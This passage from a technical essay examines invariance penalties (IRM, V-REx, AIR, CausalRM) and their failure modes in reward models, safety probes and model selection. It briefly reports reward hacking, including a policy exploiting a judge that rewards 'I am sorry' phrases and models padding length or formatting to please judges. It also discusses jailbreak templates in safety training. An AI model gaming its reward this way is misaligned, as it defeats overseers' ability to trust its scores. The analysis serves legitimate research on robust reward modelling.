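The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to draw balls around the training data. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which allows a network to recognize each one. In the two-bit problem, by contrast, all four possible inputs occur in every environment, so a predictor has no unfamiliar region in which to switch rules.

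By the theorem, a penalty near zero shows at most that a predictor is nearly invariant on examples like those in training. It doesn't show that the predictor will do well on examples unlike them, which was IRM's purpose.

### What a small measured penalty can hide

So far we have assumed an exact penalty, but in practice developers estimate it from samples. Kamath and colleagues show that even a small estimation error can make the method fail. They first trained on the environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), where both IRM and its linear version learn the digit rule. When they changed the numbers to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302) to imitate sampling noise, the linear version always predicted 0.

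The digit's best weight is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so no non-zero weight is optimal in all of them. A shift of 0.005 in the digit's error rate is the typical sampling error with 7,500 examples per environment, which is not a small dataset for human feedback.

A finite λ tolerates some noise. For the rule 0.5 · X₁, the three derivatives in the noisy environments are −0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, and their squares add up to 0.000051. Always predicting 0 raises the total loss by about 0.375 but has no penalty, so it has a lower objective than this rule only when λ exceeds about 7,400. Kamath and colleagues drew λ at random from between 100 and 1 million, the range Arjovsky and colleagues had used, so λ was often above this limit.

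The limit falls in proportion to the sample size, because the squared sampling error grows as samples shrink. It is roughly 740 with 750 examples per environment and 74 with 75. On exact data, λ must exceed about 41 before the digit rule beats the ERM solution. With very small samples, then, almost no value of λ is both strong enough to discourage the use of color and weak enough to keep the digit.

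Large networks have the opposite problem, because they can make the penalty small without learning anything invariant. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment satisfies

(dR_e/dw)² ≤ 2Lδ

where L measures how fast the derivative can change. For the squared loss used here, L is the average squared output. A network with outputs near ±1 and a total training loss of 0.001 therefore has a penalty of at most about 0.002 per environment, whichever features it used. If it has memorized the training set, the penalty is zero.

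In their Colored MNIST experiments with ResNet-18, a network far larger than the task needs, IRMv1's penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data. The penalty still helped a great deal, with test accuracy of 64.7% under the changed colors, compared with 30.9% for ERM. But training with a modified penalty reached 68.1% even though that penalty never fell as low, so a lower penalty did not mean better predictions among these models.

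Another test used linear regression with five causal and five spurious features, in two environments that differed in their noise level. Causal error is 0 when the model finds the right weights and 1 when all its weights are zero. As the second environment became more like the first, IRMv1's causal error rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then to 1.42, which is worse than setting every weight to zero.

To fix this, Yoshida and Slavakis square the derivative for each example before averaging, then give extra weight to environments where the result is large. Their best version reduced the causal error of 0.80 to 0.22, but reduced the error of 1.42 only to 1.01. Squaring first also penalizes label noise. In the original two-bit problem, it gives the correct rule 0.5 · X₁ a penalty of 0.1875 per environment, while always predicting 0 still has no penalty.

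A penalty can also be too weak at the start of training, when a network begins to favor some features over others. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyzes a simplified network that multiplies a feature by two weights in turn. The error changes in proportion to the product of the weights, but the IRMv1 penalty changes in proportion to the square of that product. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. So unless λ is large, the ordinary error determines which features start to grow. The same is true of V-REx if the error is equal in all environments when the weights are zero.

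### Making the better environment worse

V-REx penalizes differences in error, and a model can reduce a difference by improving where it does badly or by getting worse where it does well. To find out when the second option pays, take two environments with errors R₁ < R₂. The population variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference. If we average the errors instead of adding them up, the V-REx objective is

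½(R₁ + R₂) + (λ/4) · (R₂ − R₁)²

Its derivatives with respect to the two errors are

for R₁: ½ · [1 − λ(R₂ − R₁)]

for R₂: ½ · [1 + λ(R₂ − R₁)]

A positive derivative means lowering that error improves the objective. The derivative for R₂ is always positive. The derivative for R₁ turns negative when λ(R₂ − R₁) exceeds 1, and beyond that point raising the error in the easier environment improves the objective. If we add the errors instead of averaging them, as in the earlier formula for V-REx, the threshold is 2. With more than two environments and averaged errors, the objective improves when we raise the error of any environment that is more than 1/(2λ) below the average.

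In the earlier example of a reward model with one source of near-ties and one of clear cases, the best possible losses are 0.693 and 0.367, a gap of 0.326. When λ exceeds 3.07, training therefore starts to raise the loss on the clear cases instead of lowering it. The loss on the near-ties cannot go any lower, so if the model can change its predictions on the two sources separately, it gets worse on the clear cases until the gap has shrunk to 1/λ.

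| λ | Pressure on clear cases at the start | Final loss on clear cases | Final prediction for clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.32 | 0.493 | 0.66 |
| 10 | −1.13 | 0.593 | 0.57 |
| 100 | −15.8 | 0.683 | 0.51 |

At λ = 100, the reward model gives each option a probability close to 50% in comparisons that people find easy. Its errors are nearly equal across the two sources, which keeps the V-REx penalty low, but the model is nearly useless on both.

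A real model can rarely change its error in one environment alone, which offers some protection against the penalty raising the easier environment's error. Suppose λ(R₂ − R₁) is 5 and the gradients of the two errors are equally long. A small training step then still reduces the easier environment's error if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is above 2/3. If the environments call for less similar changes than that, the step increases the easier environment's error.

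The reversal follows from the method's design. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, a companion method puts negative weights on the errors of all but the worst environment, and V-REx with a very large λ optimizes only for equal errors. The hope is that a predictor with equal errors across the training environments will keep the same error in more extreme ones. This is reasonable if the environments are equally hard, because a gap in error then indicates that the predictor relies on something that varies between them.

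In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) wrote that V-REx lacked theoretical support and changed its penalty slightly, from the variance of the errors to their standard deviation. For two environments, the standard deviation is half the gap between the errors, so the derivative of the objective with respect to the easier environment's error becomes ½(1 − λ). When λ exceeds 1, raising that error lowers the objective, whatever the size of the gap. This fixed threshold makes a safe λ easier to choose, but above it the pressure to worsen the easier environment continues until the errors are equal.

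### Anchored penalties in safety training

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested V-REx directly in alignment. They wanted a language model to respond the same way to a harmful request however the user words it. Their environments are different forms of one request. Some forms, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers a program can check. Others, including common jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training), are open-ended, so a language model has to judge the responses.

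They expected V-REx to make the checkable forms worse, since models usually do better on those. Their alternative, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the checkable forms as anchors and penalizes only the open-ended ones:

Σ_open (R_open − stop[R_anchor])²

The "stop" is a *stop-gradient*. Each training step computes the anchors' current error but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty's derivative is 2(R_open − R_anchor) with respect to the open-ended error and zero with respect to the anchors' error, so the penalty doesn't directly push up the anchors' error. That error can still change, because the ordinary objective includes the anchors and all the forms share one set of weights.

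Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, for 3,000 steps on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the average for that prompt. All methods used the same groups of prompts. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the model got every form right. The researchers used different models and procedures to write the prompts in the "shifted" data.

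| Test data | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 |
| Safety, shifted | 13.73 | 8.82 | 60.78 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 |
| Moral reasoning, shifted | 14.71 | 3.68 | 47.79 |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 |
| Mathematics, shifted | 40.71 | 42.48 | 61.06 |

AIR's gain on shifted safety prompts is too large to be chance. Judging by the scores, there were 102 groups, of which GRPO got 14 right and AIR 62. With a second reinforcement learning method, GSPO, AIR raised the score on the same prompts from 16.67% to 63.73%. The evidence against V-REx is strong on familiar safety and moral prompts, where it did much worse than GRPO, but weaker on shifted safety prompts, where it got 9 groups right, only 5 fewer than GRPO.

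None of V-REx's scores on familiar data corresponds to a whole number of groups, for either reinforcement learning method. For safety, the other methods' scores imply 104 groups, but V-REx's score of 35.40% would be 36.8 groups. The V-REx scores may be averages over several runs, or they may contain a mistake.

#### Whether V-REx had a fair chance

Wang and colleagues tried several penalty weights for AIR and found that about 0.0008 to 0.001 worked best. They do not report what weight they used for V-REx or whether they tuned it. A badly chosen weight can make even a well-designed penalty fail, so the comparison favors AIR.

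If V-REx also used a weight of 0.0008, the derivation above would predict no reversal, because a reversal would require a gap in error above 1,250, and rewards in this experiment range from −2 to 3.75. But by the same arithmetic, AIR would change the pressure on the open-ended forms by less than 2%, which is hard to reconcile with its large gains.

This may be partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each prompt. If all three sampled responses receive the same reward, the rewards provide no training signal and only the penalty affects the update. The threshold of 1 therefore applies to the simple objective and can't be used to determine what happened in this experiment.

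The small loss on mathematics fits the proposed explanation, because programs can check most mathematical answers and the forms differ less in reliability there. However, the published accuracies combine anchors and open-ended forms, so they don't show whether V-REx made the anchors worse. Separate scores for anchors and open-ended forms at several V-REx weights would show whether it did.

#### Wrong anchors and real improvements

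AIR depends on correct anchors. In a stress test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended responses with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". GRPO learned to exploit the rule and did badly according to a stricter judge, while AIR retained much better behavior. Wang and colleagues did not test the opposite case, a sound judge with faulty anchors.

A correct mathematical answer earns a reward of 2.5 and a wrong one −1. Suppose the model solves every problem correctly, but the answer key is wrong for 30% of the anchors. The anchors then earn an average of 0.7 · 2.5 − 0.3 · 1 = 1.45, while the open-ended forms earn 2.5. The formula suggests that AIR would treat this difference as a sign of a problem and push the open-ended performance down.

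The penalty also resists real improvement above the anchor. Its derivative changes sign whenever the open-ended forms earn more than the anchors, whether the model has fooled the judge or become better at open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this surplus as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits flaws in the reward. A one-sided penalty that acts only when the open-ended forms lag behind would spare real improvements, but it would also leave inflated scores unpenalized, because the two average rewards are not enough to tell the cases apart.

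On the safety prompts, a model could also score well by refusing everything, because they all come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The moral and mathematical results make blanket refusal unlikely, but testing whether the model responds to intent would require harmless requests in the same jailbreak-like wording.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart the model's activations were for different forms of one request. The average distance from the center of the group fell from 86.47 with GRPO to 71.54 with AIR. Shrinking all the activations would produce the same drop, so this would be stronger evidence of invariance if they had compared it with the distance between different requests.

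### Reward models and small probes

The gap between IRM and IRMv1 may matter more for monitors than for reward models. In the two-bit problem with logistic loss, IRMv1 fails only if the invariant feature predicts the label more than about 92% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed often enough that preference data are probably too noisy for this failure to occur. A probe for harmful requests may have much cleaner labels, and it is linear in the activations, as the faulty rule is linear in the two bits. The limits will differ with more features, but developers can check for canceling errors by comparing the average prediction with the average label for each format in each environment.

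Reward models are at greater risk than linear probes of switching rules outside their training data. Training a reward model also adjusts the underlying language model, so it can learn to ignore length in one range and reward it in another. A linear probe cannot do this because it applies the same weights to every text. Suppose a reward model's comparisons contain answers of 50 to 400 words, and it has learned to ignore length within that range. The penalty does not determine how it scores an answer of 900 words. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because, if very long answers score well, the language model being trained will learn to produce them. Developers can guard against this by including padded and shortened answers well beyond the usual range and by repeating the test on responses produced during reinforcement learning.

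Overfitting to small samples affects probes most. A probe may have several thousand weights and only a few hundred training examples, so it can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones. Its IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero regardless of what it has learned. Calculating the penalty on new examples from each environment avoids this problem, though the estimate will be noisy with only a few dozen examples per environment. A reward model has many more training examples, and disagreement among annotators keeps its loss well above zero unless it memorizes the comparisons.

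The reversal in V-REx can affect both reward models and probes, because it requires only that error differ between environments. Preference datasets differ in how often annotators agree, and plain requests are usually easier for a probe to classify than requests hidden in a story or a piece of code. One remedy is to subtract from each environment's error the lowest error achievable there. In the example with near-ties and clear cases, this excess error is zero for both sources, so the penalty disappears. That lowest error is hard to estimate, however. A model trained on one source alone gives an estimate, but if it exploits the correlation between length and preference in that source, the estimate will be lower than any model that ignores length can achieve.

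## When removing presentation also removes substance

A model that ignores length loses accuracy whenever length helps predict which answer is rated better. That loss is intended if length only helped because annotators like long answers. But if longer or better formatted answers actually tend to be better, training that removes every trace of presentation also removes information about quality.

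### Equal approval of unequal answers

Suppose that 70% of formatted answers and 40% of plain ones are good, and that a judge model approves or rejects each answer. A developer who wants the judge to ignore formatting might require it to approve both groups at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any judge meeting this requirement satisfies

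error(formatted) + error(plain) ≥ |P(good | formatted) − P(good | plain)|

The right-hand side is 0.3 here. The judge's approval rate in a group can differ from the share of good answers only if the judge makes mistakes, so its error rate in that group is at least as large as the difference. If the judge approves a share a of both groups, its error rates are at least |0.7 − a| and |0.4 − a|, which add up to at least 0.3 for any a.

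The choice of a determines how errors are divided between formatted and plain answers. At a = 0.7, an otherwise flawless judge makes no mistakes on formatted answers but approves half of the bad plain ones. At a = 0.55, it misjudges 15% of each group. If 90% of all answers are formatted, the judge with a = 0.7 has an overall error rate of only 3%, which can hide how often it misjudges plain answers.

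A perfect judge approves 70% of formatted answers and 40% of plain ones, so it fails the requirement of equal approval rates. Yet it ignores formatting in the sense that matters, because turning a plain answer into a list would not change its verdict. Zhao and Gordon show that loosening the requirement lowers the bound by the size of the gap allowed, so letting the approval rates differ by 10 percentage points reduces it from 0.3 to 0.2.

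The effect is smaller for a reward model, because it ranks answers instead of approving them. Suppose its scores have the same distribution for formatted and plain answers, and it scores good answers above bad ones within each group. Two answers drawn at random, one from each group, differ in quality 54% of the time. The model misranks them only when both scores lie between the 30th and 60th percentiles and the plain answer scores higher, which happens in 0.3 · 0.3 / 2 = 4.5% of all draws. So it is wrong in 8.3% of the comparisons where quality differs, and every mistake puts a bad plain answer above a good formatted one.

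Methods such as DANN match the distributions of features, and any verdict computed from matched features has the same approval rate in both groups, so the bound covers them too. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had derived an earlier version for two environments:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(features))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. With perfectly matched features, this bound is only 0.033 in the 70/40 example, so the later bound is much stronger.

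Matching can fail even when both environments have the same share of positive examples. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, inputs in the first environment lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. Inputs in the second lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors. Adding 1 to the first set of inputs and subtracting 1 from the second matches the two distributions exactly, but it gives the positives in each environment the same values as the negatives in the other. Any rule based on the shifted inputs then has error rates in the two environments that add up to 1.

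Zhao and Gordon also tested how much matching reduces accuracy in practice. They predicted which American adults earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women in the data. An adversary like DANN's was trained to predict a person's gender from the features.

| Weight on the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
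| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.02 to the errors. The errors already exceeded the bound of 0.197 before the adversary was added, so the theorem did not force them to rise. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 and barely reduced the gap further, which suggests that an overly strong penalty destroys more useful information than the theorem requires. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls feature matching "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ. That claim is too strong for noisy tasks, where a judge that already makes many mistakes may lose little from feature matching.

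### Holding substance fixed

The natural reply is to compare good answers with good answers and bad with bad. Conditional invariance requires that

P(score | good, formatted) = P(score | good, plain)

and the same for bad answers. C-DANN and the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues both pursue this goal. A judge that approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones in each group meets it. This judge approves 66% of formatted answers and 42% of plain ones, and its error rates add up to 0.2, which no judge with equal approval rates can achieve. Requiring equal error rates would also leave room for a perfect judge, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out.

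Asking for both kinds of invariance at once is worse than asking for either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when the groups differ in their share of positives, features that hide the group both overall and within each class contain no information about the label. The 70/40 example shows why. Let G be the distribution of features among good answers and B the distribution among bad ones, each the same in both groups. Hiding the group overall then requires

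0.7 · G + 0.3 · B = 0.4 · G + 0.6 · B

which simplifies to G = B, so good and bad answers look identical.

Conditional invariance depends on labels that reflect substance, and preference data may not provide them. Suppose that only 40% of answers in each group are good, but annotators mistake half of the bad formatted answers for good ones. The recorded share of good formatted answers is then 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7, which gives the same 70/40 split as before. A judge that reproduces these labels satisfies conditional invariance on the recorded data while approving half of the bad formatted answers. Equal approval is the right requirement here, since a perfect judge would approve 40% of both groups. Because the recorded labels are the same in both cases, a developer cannot determine from them which requirement to use.

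To settle this, developers need good and bad answers in both formatted and plain styles, with quality checked independently by a program or careful graders. With about 400 answers for each of the four combinations, they could estimate each approval rate to within 5 percentage points. Alternatively, they can write every answer in both styles. Both groups then contain the same share of good answers, so the bound is zero and equal approval rates need not cause any errors. This works only if rewriting an answer never changes whether it is good.

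### Stability that goes too far

A constant score is the extreme case of *excessive invariance*, in which a model's output stays the same after a change that alters the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using an image classifier that can run in reverse. Its last layer separates an image's class scores from a remainder that classification ignores. The researchers combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

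Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual training loss. Once a few features predict the label well, the loss does little to make a network use the others, even if people would consider them essential. More data of the same kind may not help. One of their networks distinguished points on a small sphere from points on a large one with 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the network's prediction.

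Training for stability can make this worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined digit classifiers that resist small changes to the pixels. On 87% of test images, one classifier's prediction was correct and provably stayed the same if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits, and 40 people labeled the results. The model agreed with the people on 12% of these images. The proof was valid, but it treated every change within the limit as irrelevant. On a wider set of edits of this size that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed 8% to 27% of the time.

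The paper explains this with a small model. One feature has size ½ and always gives the right answer. Another has size 1 and is nearly always right in the training data but little better than chance elsewhere. A disturbance of up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second, so training for stability selects the second, spurious feature.

The same thing can happen with rewritten text. Suppose a language model rewrites answers to change their tone, but in 5% of cases it accidentally turns a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Let c be +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Let l be +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, and suppose that l matches c 80% of the time and that rewriting never changes it. We train the score s · c + t · l to predict c with the loss ½(score − c)², and add λ times the squared change in score under rewriting. The best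 weights are

s = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.4λ) and t = 0.6 · (1 − s)

With no penalty (λ = 0), s is 1 and t is 0, so the model ignores length. At λ = 10, s is 0.14 and t is 0.52. Once λ exceeds about 2.7, length determines every verdict and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. If only 1% of the rewrites are faulty, that threshold rises to about 13.

Measuring how much a rewrite changes the meaning does not avoid the problem. A perfect distance measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any input by finding the nearest labeled neighbor. They also trained digit classifiers to ignore small rotations and shifts, which do not change the digit. This increased agreement with people, but models trained to resist large pixel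 changes still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did. Label-changing pairs address the problem more directly, and the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains on both these and label-preserving pairs.

### Features that fail in a new environment

Both problems can leave a model with features that no longer distinguish good from bad. To detect this, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split a model's error in a new environment into four parts:

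error = A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

A is the error on the training environments. B is the lowest error that any final layer could achieve in the new environment using the model's features. C is the error in the new environment of the single final layer that does best on the old and new environments together. D is the error of the model as trained, also in the new environment. If B − A is large, the features no longer separate the classes, and retraining the last layer cannot help. If D − C is large, the features are adequate but training gave the final layer the wrong weights.

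On the tumor slides from WILDS, every hospital has the same share of tumors, so the label-shift bound is zero. Early in training, when the features still identified the hospital, D − C was the largest part of the error at the test hospital, and a better final layer could have fixed it. As training continued, the features of different hospitals became harder to tell apart, even under ERM. B − A then varied widely between training runs and was the largest part of the error for the models that did well.

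Galstyan and colleagues caution that the causal link is unclear, and they found no correlation across models between invariance and total error on this dataset. They also trained only a final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network whose features clearly identified the hospital. This model's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. A model can therefore do well without invariant features, but the comparison doesn't establish that invariance caused the failure, because the two networks also differ in design and pretraining.

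Results on a variant of Colored MNIST favor invariance. Most methods had error rates above 80% in new environments, but one that removed environment information among examples with the same label reached 9%, equal to its training error. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and increased the training error. The same paper also proves that if the training error is zero and the features are conditionally invariant across old and new environments, the error in the new environments is also zero. Developers cannot check this invariance without data from the new environments.

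### Length, hedging, citations and confident tone

Some features of a text are informative in one answer and misleading in another. In the earlier case, formatted answers really are better, and there are equal numbers of formatted and plain answers. A judge that cannot assess the content at all would be right 65% of the time if it approved formatted answers and rejected plain ones. The best rule that ignores formatting is to approve everything, which is right 55% of the time, so formatting is useful evidence in this case.

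Reinforcement learning can make formatting useless as evidence of quality. A language model trained against this judge learns to format every answer. If the answers are otherwise unchanged, 55% of the formatted ones are now good, but the judge approves them all, so it loses its advantage. There is therefore more reason to discount such evidence in a reward model than in a monitor whose inputs do not adapt to it.

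Ignoring hedges altogether would be a mistake, because a hedge can change what a sentence claims. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug may be safe in pregnancy, but no trial has tested it" make different claims. A rewriter that deletes the hedge to neutralize the tone accidentally creates a pair with different correct labels. But an answer that hedges about 7 × 8 deserves no credit for caution, because the result is not in doubt.

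A citation to a source that supports the claim lets the reader check it, but an invented citation makes the answer worse than no citation would. A judge that ignores citations treats real and invented ones alike, and one that rewards any citation encourages invented ones. Only a judge that can look up the source can score both correctly. A confident tone is informative if the writer is usually right when confident, but anyone can imitate it. A monitor that looks for deception may need to flag confident falsehoods, although role-play makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie. Extra length can also be substance or padding, for example in a mathematical proof.

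How these features should affect the reward therefore depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose a hedge should add 1 point when the evidence is weak and subtract 1 when it is strong, and both cases are equally common. Hedging is then uncorrelated with reward both in a perfect reward model and in one that ignores hedging. A penalty on that correlation, like the decorrelation term Ye and colleagues use for spurious attributes, would be the same for both models.

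### A flat length curve

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, report that the reward from their model, CausalRM, changes very little with response length. CausalRM splits a language model's numerical representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. Training adjusts the parts to make an adversary fail at predicting the preference from the second.

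One evaluation of CausalRM grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods aimed specifically at length bias. The standard reward model favored shorter solutions here, although reward models usually favor longer ones.

The preferred solutions are the correct ones, so the test holds correctness fixed, as conditional invariance requires. But the requirement also applies to wrong solutions, which the test leaves out. A reward model that gave every correct solution 1 point, short wrong ones 0 and long wrong ones 2 would have a flat curve, yet it would prefer every long wrong solution to any correct one. A flat average can also hide a penalty for length if longer solutions mostly belong to harder problems, because a bonus for difficulty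 could cancel the penalty.

A reward model can have a flat curve and still make many mistakes, as CausalRM's accuracy shows. On pairs from MATH, the harder of the two datasets used for the curve, it chose the correct solution 58.4% of the time, slightly less than the standard reward model's 60.2%. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, it was more accurate than the standard model, at 81.7% compared with 75.5%.

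Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward is sensitive to correctness, which a length curve does not measure. They changed the final answer in correct solutions to a wrong one, and in wrong solutions to the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of 700 edits in each direction that moved the reward the right way.

| Reward model | Correct to wrong: reward fell | Wrong to correct: reward rose |
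|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

This is much better evidence for CausalRM than the flat curve. A model that scored only whether the final answer matched the working would have lowered the reward after both kinds of edit. The test cannot show whether CausalRM detects errors in the working, and the second column suggests that it rewards a correct answer even when the working leads to a different one.

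InfoRM, an earlier method, passes the whole summary through a bottleneck meant to filter out irrelevant information. Its score depends only weakly on the final answer, which looks like excessive invariance. As a result, a language model trained against it fell from 53.3% to 24.9% accuracy on MATH. Yang and colleagues found that the model often left out the required final answer, so some of the drop may reflect missing answers rather than worse mathematics.

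It is less clear why CausalRM's curve is so flat. Its adversary removes information about preferences from the list that the reward ignores. If length predicts preferences, this should push length into the list that the reward uses. Jacobsen and colleagues used a similar adversary to make a classifier use more of the available information. Yet when Yang and colleagues removed the adversary, the deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.13, so the adversary reduces the dependence on length in this experiment. Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can recover the right features from sufficiently varied environments, but CausalRM's training does not use environments.

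### The size of the gap in reward models and monitors

The label-shift bound applies here exactly, because it is arithmetic and holds for any predictor. How much it matters depends on the real difference in quality between the groups. For reward models, part of the measured difference comes from annotators' tastes, and removing that part loses no information about quality. If developers avoid the bound by writing every answer in both styles, they need to check the rewrites most carefully where the substance depends on a small part of the text, such as a minus sign in a proof or the word "not" in a safety instruction.

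Monitors and probes can face far larger gaps. Suppose that 90% of the requests in a known jailbreak template are harmful, compared with 5% of ordinary requests. If a probe flags both groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 0.85. Matching the activations it reads across the two groups would therefore be a serious mistake. Matching them separately for harmful and harmless requests would avoid this problem, but it requires harmless requests in the jailbreak template. These are rare in real traffic but easy to produce, for example by putting a request for a soup recipe into the template.

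## Choosing a model without data from the new conditions

An invariance penalty works only at a suitable strength. In the two-bit problem with 7,500 examples per environment, λ had to lie between about 41 and 7,400 for IRMv1 to favor the digit rule. Researchers working with real data don't know such limits in advance, so they train many candidates with different settings and keep one. This step, called model selection, includes choosing the hyperparameters, random seed and checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). Researchers ordinarily keep the candidate that does best on held-out data resembling the test data, but in domain generalization they have no such data.

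### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. The value of λ helps determine the final predictor, just as the network's weights do, and choosing it well requires an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. They therefore consider a domain generalization method incomplete without a selection rule. In some earlier papers, researchers did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have tuned them on the test data.

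DomainBed applies three rules to the same random search of 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation.** Researchers set aside 20% of each training domain, pool these parts and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test examples resemble the training examples.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, researchers train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. They average the results, pick the best setting and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one distribution over domains.
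- **Test-domain validation.** Researchers keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. This assumes access to labeled data from the new conditions, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark. They limit it to 20 queries per method, one for each setting, and allow only the final checkpoint.

The third rule is still useful for checking whether a search produced any good model. It also reveals very little about the test domain, since choosing one of 20 models conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

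### How a shared shortcut survives validation

On Colored MNIST, all nine methods in DomainBed averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% accuracy across the test domains under training-domain validation, but none scored near 52% in any single domain. The table gives accuracy (%) for ERM and IRM in each test domain, named by how often color matches the label.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
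|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test-domain validation | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

When the test domain is one of the first two, the training data includes the reversed domain. Color then matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so even ERM relies on the digit and comes close to the 75% ceiling. Testing on the reversed domain is harder, because color matches the label 85% of the time in the two training domains.

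Color also matches the label in 85% of the validation data, so a network that follows color scores higher than one that follows the digit, which is right on 75%. Researchers using this rule therefore keep the color network, and a larger validation set would only make them more confident in the wrong choice. The rule also undermines IRM in particular, because any λ large enough to make the network give up color lowers its validation accuracy. Although the search drew λ from between 0.1 and 100,000, researchers end up with a value too small to matter, which would explain why IRM's scores are almost the same as ERM's.

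Holding out one training domain for validation does not help when the test domain reverses the relationship between color and label. A network trained where color matches the label 90% of the time still does well where it matches 80% of the time, and vice versa, so color again looks reliable.

The low scores in the other two columns have a different cause. Suppose color matches the label for 80% of examples in one training domain and 10% in the other. A network trained only on the first follows color and is right 10% of the time on the second. A network trained only on the second learns the opposite association and is right 20% of the time on the first. These average 15%, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50%. The selection rule therefore favors settings under which networks barely learn, and most methods did score close to 50% in these columns. IRM has a further handicap because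 it needs to compare domains, and only one domain remains when the other is left out.

Under test-domain validation, IRM reached 65.2% on the reversed domain. The search had therefore produced a good model, but selecting by training-domain validation led to one that scored 10.1%. The next best method under test-domain validation was MMD with 50.2%, which is no better than always giving the same answer, and ERM scored lower still, at 30.0%.

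Researchers could have identified the better network from the training domains, because the color network's accuracy differs between them and the digit network's does not. Pooling the validation data hides this difference. But researchers who selected for equal accuracy alone might pick a network that always gives the same answer, so they would have to decide how much accuracy to trade for equality. Some earlier researchers selected models by the full training objective, including the penalty. This can help with choosing a checkpoint at a fixed λ, but not with choosing λ itself, because a smaller λ gives the same model a lower objective value.

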